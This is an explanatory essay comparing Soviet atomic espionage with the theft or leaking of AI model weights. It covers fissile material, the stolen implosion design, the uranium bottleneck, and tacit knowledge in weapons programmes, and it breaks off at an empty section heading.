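# Leaking Atomic Secrets and Leaking AI Model Weights: How the Two Differ

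## What is an atomic secret, and what are model weights?

Atomic secrets are information about building nuclear weapons that one government keeps from others. In the 1940s, a handful of people inside the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, passed some of it to the Soviet Union. Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. Together with the model's structure, they determine what it can do. Many companies that build the most capable models keep the weights to themselves, and writers who worry about a leak often cite the atomic spies as the precedent. How good a precedent that is depends on what each kind of leak gives the recipient.

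### Fissile material and bomb design

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting atoms. When a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, that nucleus splits and releases energy and more neutrons. Those neutrons can split other nuclei, and under the right conditions this chain reaction sustains itself. Material that can sustain such a reaction is called fissile material, and the two kinds that matter most for weapons are uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

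Both are hard to get. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, according to *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a guide from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US science advocacy group. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which differs only by three extra neutrons in each nucleus. The two behave almost identically, so separating them, called enrichment, is difficult and expensive. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so states make it by exposing uranium to neutrons in a reactor and then extracting the plutonium from the used fuel. Uranium and plutonium are different elements, so ordinary chemistry can separate them, but the used fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling. The Union of Concerned Scientists considers the lack of usable fissile material the main constraint on building nuclear weapons.

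Designing the bomb is a separate job. The designers have to bring the material together so quickly that it explodes before it can blow itself apart. The first weapons did this in two ways. The gun-type design, which the United States used against Hiroshima, drives two pieces of enriched uranium together. The implosion design, used against Nagasaki, uses explosives to compress a plutonium core until it can sustain a chain reaction. The gun-type design is simpler, but it does not suit plutonium, in which the reaction tends to start too early.

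Producing the bomb's fuel cost far more than designing the bomb. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) breaks down the almost $1.9 billion the programme spent up to the end of 1945. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the enrichment plants stood, took 63 percent, and Hanford in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium, took 21 percent. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, took 4 percent. Nearly three quarters of the total appears to have gone on construction and other one-off costs, and the rest on day-to-day running. On seeing Los Alamos, the physicist Niels Bohr reportedly remarked that the Americans had turned the whole country into a factory, as he had always said a bomb would require. Wellerstein argues that the wartime German programme failed because it never got near an industrial scale, although German scientists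 were not far behind in their understanding.

The 4 percent measures what the work cost, which may be a poor guide to how much time someone else would save by being given the result. Los Alamos staff first planned to use the gun-type design for both uranium and plutonium. If they had not found implosion to replace it for plutonium, the $390 million spent at Hanford would not have produced a weapon.

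The phrase "atomic secret" also covers things of very different value. Before the bombing of Hiroshima, physicists in many countries already knew the basic science, including chain reactions and the general ideas behind enrichment and reactors. According to Wellerstein, the hard part was the chemistry, the metallurgy, the engineering know-how and the specific construction of the production plants, all of which the US government left out of its published account of the project. A foreign power had reason to spy for those details and for the bomb designs.

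### Knowledge that documents do not carry

Some of that know-how would have been difficult to pass on even with everyone's consent. People can write down explicit knowledge and hand it over as text, drawings or files. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people gain by doing the work, and documents convey it only in part. The idea comes from the Hungarian-British chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist, for example, stays upright without being able to say how, and a beginner who has read a full account of balance and steering will still fall off.

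The same thing happens in laboratories. Michael Aaron Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes the case of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventor, E. O. Lawrence, and his group at Berkeley published many papers about it, but early builders elsewhere still often failed unless they had one of Lawrence's students with them. When Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, decided to build a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure it worked.

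Tacit knowledge can, however, be built into a product. Dennis also describes the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get the reaction to work. Now a laboratory buys a standard machine and trains its staff to use it, and does not need the skill that went into inventing the method. Someone who receives a bomb design is in roughly Tuve's position. The recipient of a finished AI model is closer to the laboratory that buys the machine, because of how such models are made.

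### Weights, training and inference

Present-day AI models are neural networks, which consist of very large numbers of simple calculating units arranged in layers and joined by connections. A weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. Text or an image enters the network as numbers, each layer transforms them according to the weights, and the last layer produces an answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written for governments, gives the example of an image model, in which the first layers may respond to edges and basic shapes while deeper ones combine these into patterns such as faces.

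Developers produce the weights through training rather than choosing them by hand. Their computers run examples through the network, measure the error in each output, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. The first stage, pre-training, repeats this over billions or trillions of examples and gives the model a broad base of information. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the second stage, post-training, the developer refines the model with selected examples and feedback on its answers. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues.

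Inference is the use of the finished model to get answers or work from it. The weights stay fixed while the computer applies them to each new request. Both training and inference need compute, meaning specialised chips and the power to run them, but training a model takes far more than answering one request. Some older figures on this gap come from RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights. It cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. At that rate, the money that trained GPT-4 would have paid for inference on more than 11 trillion words. Inference is still expensive in total, because serving millions of users takes a great many chips.

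Training produces a large file (RAND put the leading models of 2024 in the terabytes and expected them to grow). The file contains only numbers, so computers can copy it exactly. An exact copy has the same abilities as the original when it runs on suitable machines with the right software. Copies of that copy work just as well, and the owner still has the original. A spy can also photograph a bomb drawing, and the photograph may be as useful as the drawing. But someone still has to build the bomb from it, whereas a person who copies the weights already has the model.

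Besides the weights file, a user needs the architecture, the structure that developers fix before training and that the weights fit into. RAND treats this as a modest obstacle, since someone with the weights might work out the architecture from how the weights are organised. The file also leaves out the rest of a commercial product, such as the chat window and the filters that block harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with other software.

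### Instructions and finished products

The main difference between the two kinds of leak is therefore that an atomic leak passed on instructions for making something, while a weights leak passes on the finished product, though it still needs machines to run on. The atomic spies handed over papers on producing fissile material as well as on the bomb itself, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build the reactors and plants, and learn the work. Whoever receives a set of weights can skip the equivalent stage, because training has already turned the data, the chips and the developers' skill into numbers. RAND says it concentrates on weights partly because they are the culmination of everything difficult that went into the model.

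A finished model can run on computers that don't belong to its developer, as an authorised case shows. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its supercomputer Venado, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running o3, a reasoning model made by OpenAI. The laboratory supplied the chips but had not trained o3.

In *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls a model "just a large file of numbers on a server" and compares its theft to Nazi Germany receiving an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. The comparison is right that the thief gets the product without having to make it, but it is loose in other respects. Weights can be run and copied any number of times, whereas a bomb works once. A stolen bomb needs only an aircraft to carry it, but weights must be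 loaded onto suitable chips, and the number of chips limits how much work the model can do at once.

AI companies also keep algorithmic insights secret. These are the methods and design know-how that developers use to build and improve models, and they resemble a bomb design far more closely than weights do. Aschenbrenner likens them to blueprints. A rival who learns a better training method still has to gather the data, find the compute and train the model, and will probably need some of the tacit skill of the people who devised the method. Methods are also much smaller than weights. RAND points out that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture, which nobody could do with terabytes of weights, and that many more employees need to know the architecture than need to read the full weights. "AI secrets" is therefore about as loose a term as "atomic secrets", and a claim about stolen weights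 may not hold for stolen methods, especially if it concerns how long the theft stays useful.

### Spying, leaking and theft

Discussions of AI security often treat as one three acts that have different consequences. The first is spying for a state, in which someone secretly passes material to one government. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos, did this when he gave documents on the implosion design to the Soviet Union. The government that receives the material has good reason to keep quiet about it.

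In the second, someone leaks the material to the public, so rivals, criminals, researchers and curious people all get it at once. RAND counts at least one past case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable AI models of its day leaked irreversibly in this way. It cites news reports about a language model from Meta, which appeared online in 2023, and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in early 2024.

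The third act is theft by an outsider, a person or group with no authorised access, typically through hacking. The outsider may work for a government, and may keep the material or publish it. Who takes the weights therefore does not determine who ends up with them. The word "leaker" describes only who takes them. It means an insider who passes protected material on without authority, whether to one recipient or to everyone, so it applies to Fuchs but not to a foreign hacker.

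Some related acts fall outside all three. Bengio and colleagues define whistleblowing as a member's disclosure of illegal or unethical activities inside an organisation, and an employee can report wrongdoing at an AI company without handing over a model. A company that publishes its own weights for anyone to download has released an open-weight model, which is not a leak. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model has its own weights, though it may imitate much of what the stronger one can do.

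## How much did spies speed up the Soviet bomb?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Most estimates are that spying brought that date forward by one to three years, but the historian Michael Gordin thinks it is an open question whether it saved any time at all. The effect is hard to estimate partly because the spies supplied only some of what the project needed, and the Soviets had to find or build the rest however good their information was.

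### What the spies passed on

The first important document to reach Moscow was the report of Britain's MAUD committee, which arrived in October 1941, before the Manhattan Project existed. The British government had asked the committee's six physicists whether a uranium bomb was possible. They thought it was, and that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough. David Holloway, the historian who wrote the standard account of the Soviet project, says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that the report had little effect at first. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who received the report, suspected a trap. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead the Soviet project, did not see it until late 1942. He then told his superiors that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought.

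Richer material followed from people working on the Manhattan Project and on the related work in Britain and Canada.

| Spy | Position | What he passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist at Los Alamos, later at Harwell in Britain | The implosion design; the behaviour of plutonium; electromagnetic separation of uranium; early ideas for a hydrogen bomb |
| Ted Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | The need for implosion, independently of Fuchs; methods of separating uranium |
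| David Greenglass | Machinist at Los Alamos | A sample of part of the plutonium bomb's triggering mechanism |
| Alan Nunn May | British physicist working in Canada | Data on the Chalk River reactor; 162 micrograms of uranium |
| Russell McNutt | Engineer | Plant designs for Oak Ridge |
| Unidentified | Unknown | Data on plutonium |

*Spies* (2009), by John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev, puts the total at about 10,000 pages of technical material. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010), Gordin spoke of about 1,000 pages of very pertinent information. The two figures may measure different things, since much of what spies collect is marginal or out of date. The physical samples were tiny. A laboratory might have learned something from Nunn May's 162 micrograms, but a bomb needs kilograms.

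The most valuable intelligence was probably the warning that a gun-type plutonium bomb would fizzle, which Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues (2011) single out in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*, a set of reviews of Gordin's book *Red Cloud at Dawn*. Some atoms in reactor-made plutonium split without being struck by a neutron (spontaneous fission), and this sets off the chain reaction too early. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to measure, so according to Holloway this was entirely new to them. Fuchs and Hall both reported the problem and said the answer was implosion. Because the two men worked separately, the Soviets had some assurance that American counter-intelligence had not planted the idea.

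Historians disagree about how much of the bomb's design the spies passed on. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that Fuchs and Hall gave only the basic idea of implosion, with no scales or formulas, and left the Soviets to work out the rest. But Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's book, credits Fuchs with a sketch of the bomb that showed its components and important dimensions. Holloway's version is easier to believe because it comes partly from Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory and used the material. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had decided to copy the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to work quickly, and they could hardly have done that from a basic idea alone. Their bomb was probably not an exact replica, since that would have cost more to make.

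### What the United States published itself

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released an official history of the Manhattan Project, written by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Officials had vetted it carefully and, according to Gordin, left in only what a well-equipped laboratory could work out for itself within one to two years.

Soviet planners could learn from the published Smyth Report how many plants they would need, in what order the processes ran, and what factory workers had to know. They translated it and distributed it widely, and it served as a textbook for thousands of engineers and workers who were new to the field. The stolen papers could not serve this purpose because Beria let only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies see them. Gordin argues that published material of this kind, including press reports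 and testimony to Congress, contributed more to the Soviet bomb than most people assume, and that espionage contributed less.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, approved the release because he thought only the advanced technical secrets mattered. He also wanted a clear line between what former employees could and could not discuss. Critics such as the physicist Leo Szilard objected that the general outline was itself the most useful information to give away, since it showed other countries which approach to take. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), Gordin sides mostly with the critics. Barton Bernstein, one of the reviewers in Schweber and colleagues, is more cautious and says it remains rather unclear how much the report sped up the Soviet work, or exactly how.

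Smyth's report covered the uranium bomb at length but left a large gap on the plutonium bomb, as Dennis points out. Fuchs and Hall gave the Soviets what he had left out. The value of what they stole therefore depended partly on what anyone could already read, and the stolen information and the report were more useful together than either was alone.

The biggest disclosure was the bombing of Hiroshima. After August 1945, Soviet scientists had no doubt that a bomb was possible, which nobody on the American project could be certain of until about 1943. Any estimate of what the spies achieved has to start from what the Soviet Union would have had without them. It would still have known that the bomb worked, and it would have had Smyth's outline of how the Americans built it.

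### What no document could supply

The first thing the Soviets lacked was uranium. During the war Kurchatov had good intelligence but could do little with it. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, whose calculations had helped start the British bomb project, explained why in a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. One type of reactor needed more heavy water, which is made with a heavier form of hydrogen, than the Soviets had. The other type used graphite and needed far more uranium than they could get.

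Kurchatov even asked the Americans for uranium, requesting eight tons of oxide and eight tons of salts under Lend-Lease, the wartime aid programme. Groves did not want to help, but he feared that a refusal would reveal why the United States wanted uranium for itself, so he sent 1,000 pounds of salts and two pounds of metal. According to Ethan Pollock, in Schweber and colleagues, this backfired because Stalin already knew about the American project and the shipment helped Kurchatov with his experiments.

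Groves also tried to deny uranium to everyone else. Gordin says that by the end of the war he had gained control of 97 percent of the world's known deposits, most of them in the Belgian Congo and Brazil. An Anglo-American body, the Combined Development Trust, continued the buying. The Allies also got the best ore. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, defines high-grade ore as containing 50 percent uranium or more, and says that the Soviets often had to make do with 1 or 2 percent. A ton of uranium takes 50 to 100 tons of that poorer ore, compared with two tons of ore at 50 percent.

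The plan's weakness was that it covered only known uranium deposits. Before fission was discovered at the end of 1938, uranium was useful mainly for colouring pottery glazes bright yellow, and few people had looked for it. A near-monopoly of the deposits known in 1945 was therefore little guide to what prospectors would find once a government made them search.

Soviet officials did not know in August 1945 where their uranium would come from. The deposits in Central Asia were undeveloped, and an old mine at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia would not yield much. Their first success had come in May 1945, when Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went to Germany with a search party and found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Khariton later told Holloway that, in Kurchatov's view, this find saved a year in building the first reactor. American troops had got to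 a larger stock first and removed about 1,000 tons from territory about to pass to Soviet control.

In 1946 the Soviets discovered a larger source of uranium in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in their zone of Germany. Most of the uranium for the early project came from Eastern Europe. The Soviets also mined in Central Asia, partly with prison labour, and by 1946 they had begun to exploit deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence did not know about.

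Besides getting ore, the Soviets had to extract the uranium, turn it into metal, make very pure graphite in large quantities, and build reactors that used both. Some of the expertise was German. Nikolaus Riehl, who had worked on uranium metal for the German project, became a central figure at a plant in Elektrostal, east of Moscow, that made metal for the Soviet reactors.

All this had barely begun when the war ended. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria were asking for about 400 more people, including support staff, and Holloway estimates that the whole project employed around 1,000 people or fewer. Stalin began expanding it on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, with a decree creating a special committee to run it. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. A weapons laboratory under Khariton opened that spring.

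Kurchatov's experimental reactor started up in December 1946, four years after the first American one. The first reactor built to produce plutonium, near Chelyabinsk in the Urals, followed in June 1948. It soon developed problems and had to shut down. Holloway, speaking from memory, said the shutdown lasted a year, but that would have left only about two months of operation before the bomb test, so it was probably shorter. Enrichment went even worse and produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

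Americans were shocked at how soon the Soviet test came, but it was late by the Soviets' own timetable. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947. Beria had to write to Stalin that they could not meet that deadline, and the deadline slipped again before the plutonium bomb was ready in August 1949. Throughout this time, Khariton's laboratory had the description of the bomb that Fuchs had supplied in June 1945.

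The American budget helps explain why the description was not enough. The production plants took 84 percent of the money, and Los Alamos took 4 percent. Even if the spies had copied every page at Los Alamos, the Soviet Union would still have had to pay for its own production plants like those at Oak Ridge and Hanford.

Soviet employment figures follow a similar pattern, except that about half the workforce was finding and mining uranium. Official records for 1951 show more than 600,000 people involved in some way. The CIA had estimated up to 460,000 the year before. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany, and more than 100,000 were prospecting and mining inside the Soviet Union. Another 200,000 or more worked in construction. The weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants and the plutonium works employed about 100,000 in total. The Americans had rich ore from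 the Congo and never had to build up a comparable mining workforce, so their budget understates how hard it would be for a country without such ore to get fuel.

### Estimates of the time saved

Other writers repeat Holloway's estimate more often than any other. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) he wrote that, according to the best estimates, the Soviet Union "could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952" without intelligence about the American one. Writers usually convert this to a saving of two to three years, but the dates allow a wider range, from 16 months (the start of 1951) to 40 months (the end of 1952). Carnegie Quarterly gives the same dates in almost the same words, so it is not an independent estimate. The same article also says he believed that stolen secrets cut "months or even years" from the programme. In the 2018 interview he said only that the Soviets would have gone more slowly.

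Holloway was reporting a judgement, not a calculation. He based his view that the delay would have been short on the state of Soviet science. By 1941 Khariton and his colleague Yakov Zeldovich had worked out that about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, which was the same order of magnitude as the British figure. The German invasion kept them from publishing the paper. The Soviet Union had strong schools of physics and radiochemistry, and Holloway argues that this was also why its scientists could make such good use of what the spies sent.

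Others have given somewhat lower figures. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) reports that Georgii Flerov, a physicist who urged Stalin in 1942 to start a bomb project and later worked on it under Kurchatov, told an interviewer that the spies had saved one or two years at most. He insisted that Soviet scientists had to make the explosives, the reactors and the plutonium themselves. Flerov knew the work at first hand, but like any Soviet scientist honoured for the bomb, he had a reason to play down the spies' help. The Federation of American Scientists mentions about two years, "according to some estimates", without saying whose.

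Gordin declines to estimate how much time the spies saved. He wrote in Schweber and colleagues that he avoids reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. *Red Cloud at Dawn* describes what the Soviets had to do before they could rely on stolen information. The papers were incomplete, often out of date, and in English. Beria had them checked two and three times, and set up parallel laboratories to do it. A separate group of German scientists worked on the bomb as a backup. Even with a detailed description from Fuchs, Khariton's team had to verify everything themselves. This took time and people, and Gordin thinks the checking may have used up all the time the information saved. He grants that the Soviets "surely saved much uncertainty".

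Secrecy inside the project added to the work. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his information came from, so in meetings and seminars he suggested promising lines of research, which they then investigated themselves. He gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Some of the scientists thought another Soviet team must be working on the same problems. When the truth came out in the late 1980s, many were shocked because they had believed they built the bomb on their own.

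One reply to Gordin is that checking a design is usually much easier than inventing one. A team testing a proposed arrangement of explosives knows what it is looking for and can skip the arrangements the Americans tried and abandoned. During the war, Kurchatov wrote to the Communist Party official Mikhail Pervukhin that espionage had let his team bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the problem. He may have been flattering the people who supplied him, but he was the person best placed to know. Some of the checking would also have been necessary without espionage, since anyone building a first bomb has to test its parts.

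But the reply works only if the stolen design is sound, and the American hydrogen bomb concept that Fuchs passed on in 1948 was not. The Soviets set up two groups to study the weapon and gave the intelligence to Zeldovich's group but not to Igor Tamm's. Tamm's group was asked to check the design Zeldovich's group had produced, and concluded that it would fail. Andrei Sakharov, a member of Tamm's group, then proposed a different design, which both groups developed and the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. Peierls says the ideas Fuchs had reported turned out to be misleading.

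The Soviets had much more reason to trust what they learned about the atomic bomb. Fuchs described a design that the Americans later tested in New Mexico in July 1945 and used at Nagasaki in August. After that, the only questions were whether he had described it correctly and whether Soviet workshops could make it. Gordin is probably right that checking the intelligence reduced the time it saved, but it is hard to see how checking could have eliminated the saving.

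The spies might have saved more time if Soviet leaders had acted on their reports sooner. One KGB officer recalled that Beria suspected the reports were disinformation meant to lure the Soviet Union into spending enormous sums on work with no future. Stalin, Beria and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project by 1945 but still felt no urgency. Holloway thinks espionage would have played an even greater part if they had paid more attention during the war.

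### Did uranium set the pace?

A more basic objection to crediting the spies with saving the Soviets years is that a bomb test requires both a design and fissile material. If the Soviets could not have had enough plutonium before the summer of 1949, whatever they knew, then getting a design from spies in 1945 would not have let them test any sooner than if their own physicists had finished one in 1948.

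The dates fit this argument well. Khariton's laboratory had the design for four years before it had a bomb. Gordin calls uranium the bottleneck of the Soviet project and notes that the bomb the Soviets exploded in August 1949 was the only one they had. That suggests they tested it about as soon as they had enough plutonium. The German oxide also supports the argument. If Kurchatov was right that 100 tons of it saved a year on the first reactor, that one lucky find saved about as much time as all the spying did by the lower estimates. However, a year saved on the first reactor may not have meant a full year saved on the bomb.

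American intelligence analysts made much the same argument at the time, and it led them to expect a Soviet bomb almost four years later than it came. According to Steury, they judged that the shortage of high-grade ore cancelled out anything the Soviets might have gained from espionage or from German scientists. In July 1948 they named mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and they repeated that estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

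The analysts underestimated how much uranium ore the Soviets had. In June 1947, relying on pre-war geology, they credited the Soviets with 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. But a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only likely use for calcium that pure was producing uranium metal, and the quantity implied that the Soviets might be making as much as 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts gave more weight to the geology. Their mistake doesn't refute the argument that uranium was a bottleneck, but it is a good reason not to assume a shortage will last when a government is willing to put 300,000 people to work on ending it.

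The argument also wrongly treats the design and the material as separate problems. The spies' information affected which material the Soviets could use. A gun-type bomb would have required a large quantity of highly enriched uranium, but an implosion bomb could use plutonium from a reactor. Gordin argues in *Red Cloud at Dawn* that the low-grade ore available to the Soviets was good enough for making plutonium, whereas getting enough uranium-235 from it would have been slower and more expensive.

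Implosion made the plutonium useful and reduced the amount the Soviets needed. The mass required for a chain reaction falls with the square of the density, so explosives that doubled the core's density would cut that mass to a quarter. Groves had tried to protect the American monopoly by controlling uranium, and the leaked design made that control less effective.

The Soviets still needed ore for the plutonium route because reactors consume a great deal of uranium, which is why the German oxide mattered so much. But plutonium let them avoid waiting for enrichment, which turned out to take a long time.

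Without spies, how soon the Soviets developed implosion would have depended on when they discovered that the gun design didn't work with plutonium. The Americans abandoned the plutonium gun in July 1944 and tested an implosion bomb a year later. Soviet physicists could have had small samples of plutonium from their experimental reactor in 1947. If those samples had revealed the problem, the physicists would have had about two years to solve it before they had enough plutonium for a bomb, and the lack of spies might not have delayed them at all. But the problem, spontaneous fission, gets worse the longer plutonium has spent in a reactor, so early samples could have looked harmless. The physicists might then have discovered it only from the production reactor's plutonium, in late 1948 or 1949. Another year of work at the American pace would have put the test in late 1949 or 1950, and a smaller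 laboratory in a poorer country could easily have taken longer.

Soviet uranium enrichment puts a rough limit on how much longer the bomb would have taken without spies. Holloway says that if the Soviets had had highly enriched uranium earlier, their first bomb would have been a gun-type one, which is simpler than an implosion bomb. They began to get it in 1951, so even if they had never mastered implosion, they could have tested a gun-type bomb in 1951 or 1952, once they had collected enough. Holloway gives the same dates, but on this reasoning they are pessimistic, because they apply only if Soviet physicists had not worked out implosion in time. A saving of one or two years, as Flerov thought, looks more likely than three. This estimate may be somewhat low because it leaves out any time saved by the spies' data on reactors and isotope separation.

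## Why did countries with bomb designs still have to learn to build bombs?

Even if Khariton's laboratory had received enough plutonium in 1945 along with Fuchs's description, it would still have had a lot to do. Much of what the Americans had learned at Los Alamos was not in any document. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who study how technology develops and are based at the University of Edinburgh, argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that such unwritten skill is crucial to developing the bomb. They asked whether the world could ever get rid of nuclear weapons for good, given that nobody can erase the physics. They drew on the wartime work at Los Alamos, interviews with weapon designers, and the histories of later programmes.

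### Why designers rely on judgement

Building the first atomic bomb took far more people than some physicists expected. By the spring of 1943, physicists understood the idea well enough for one of them, Robert Serber, to explain it to the first Los Alamos recruits in five lectures. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised his friend Edward Teller not to join the laboratory, thinking the bomb would be easy to put together once the fuel existed. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, its technical staff numbered about 3,000.

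Part of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, and part from the failure of the plutonium gun. But in *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the article with light changes, MacKenzie (1996) attributes much of it to practical engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen. This shows that nuclear physics was not enough, but not that the missing knowledge was tacit. Engineers and metallurgists might have been able to write it down, as MacKenzie and Spinardi admit.

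More direct evidence on that point comes from interviews the two men held with nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories, mostly American, about how designers work. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines for simulating a nuclear explosion. If anyone could have turned the craft into explicit knowledge, these designers could have, yet they said that even the best programs left out major pieces of physics. One said the programs explain at best 95 percent of what happens, and sometimes only 50 percent. Designers thought a prediction pretty good if the test came within 25 percent of the predicted yield.

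Designers said they filled the gap with judgement, a feel for which parts of a program to trust and which small changes in a weapon will matter. They learn it by working under senior colleagues, who review everything they propose. A newcomer with a good background in physics takes about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to put it all into a classified textbook but gave up, saying the subject was "too dynamic". Interviewees estimated that the United States had between fifty and seventy experienced designers in the late 1980s. Production also depended on unwritten skill, because plant workers learned to fill gaps in the specifications.

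Many of these people had a reason to stress tacit knowledge. They opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the case against a ban is stronger if only testing and seasoned experts can guarantee that a weapon works. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban also accepted the role of tacit knowledge. So did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

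A bigger problem is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact, sophisticated weapons with little margin for error. The first bombs were larger and tolerated more error. A country copying a 1945 design probably needs less judgement than a laboratory refining a 1985 one, so the interviews are better evidence about maintaining a modern arsenal than about building a first bomb.

### What "uninventing" the bomb would mean

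MacKenzie and Spinardi expect explicit knowledge held in many libraries, such as nuclear physics, to last unless there is a social catastrophe. But skill exists only in people, and it decays when they stop using it. If nobody designed or built a nuclear weapon for about two generations, the last people who knew how would die without successors. The weapons would then be uninvented in the sense that later engineers might have every drawing and still be unable to build a bomb by following them. They would have to work out the missing skills again, which would not necessarily be easier the second time.

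Some evidence suggests that judgement can fade much faster than that. The United States voluntarily stopped testing for about three years from 1958. Older staff left, and younger ones came to trust the results of their programs. After testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected many of their weapons. But three years without tests is a much smaller interruption than two generations without designers, and the laboratories found the mistake as soon as they could test again.

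Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge limits to their argument. Anyone starting again would know that a bomb is possible, which the wartime scientists did not, and could borrow skills from civil nuclear power and conventional explosives work. A crude weapon might also need much less skill than the bombs that states have built. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of the argument, they say that South Africa took short cuts of this kind to some extent. They conclude that disarmament would also require control of fissile material and a change in what governments want. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends the idea by treating disarmament as "unmaking" a whole system of materials, skills and institutions.

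### Fuchs's papers and Fuchs in person

If tacit knowledge matters as much as MacKenzie and Spinardi think, a country that receives only documents should have to repeat much of the original work, and its copy should differ slightly from the original. The Soviet Union and Britain both tried to copy the bomb used at Nagasaki. The Soviets had the papers Fuchs sent them, while Britain had Fuchs and other members of its mission to Los Alamos, which had included more than twenty people.

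Khariton first named 70 people for his weapons laboratory and had to explain why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. His scientists knew little about production, so in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer joined as his deputy to run the engineering. Khariton later wrote that the information from Fuchs had not substantially reduced the experimental work, and that Soviet staff had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The bomb they tested differed only slightly from the American one.

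This fits the theory, but the Soviet case is a weak test of it. Khariton's laboratory had to wait for plutonium anyway, so the four years between receiving the design and testing the bomb are poor evidence of how long the learning took. Soviet scientists also repeated some of the work deliberately, because Beria did not trust the spies.

The British had to leave their written records behind when American law ended the collaboration in 1946, so they compiled a manual from memory, hoping to spare themselves what they called "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs was especially useful because his spying had given him an outstanding memory of what the laboratory had done, and he had kept papers that his colleagues had not. Even so, Britain took five years to build a bomb, from 1947 to 1952, longer than the Americans had taken. Planners in 1944 had expected a research establishment of fewer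 than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them worked on weapons.

The British could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but they often did not know how the Americans had made the parts. No member of the British mission had worked on everything. The British also did not copy the Nagasaki bomb exactly. The Americans had assembled it on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe to take off with a complete weapon, so they changed the design to let the crew finish assembling it in flight.

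That change was a choice about safety, so it is weak evidence about whether Britain could have made an exact copy. Britain also had less money for producing fuel, and other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff, which could help explain the delay. Some of the knowledge the British lacked had been written down, such as tables of experimental results that had stayed at Los Alamos. The British had to repeat those experiments, but stolen photographs of the tables could have spared them the work.

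Comparing the two countries also gives some evidence against the theory. Britain had people with experience of the work, but took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had only documents. This was probably because Stalin gave the bomb far more money and labour than the British government did. If so, a state can make up for missing experience with more money and labour, at least when it already has good scientists.

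### Livermore's failed tests

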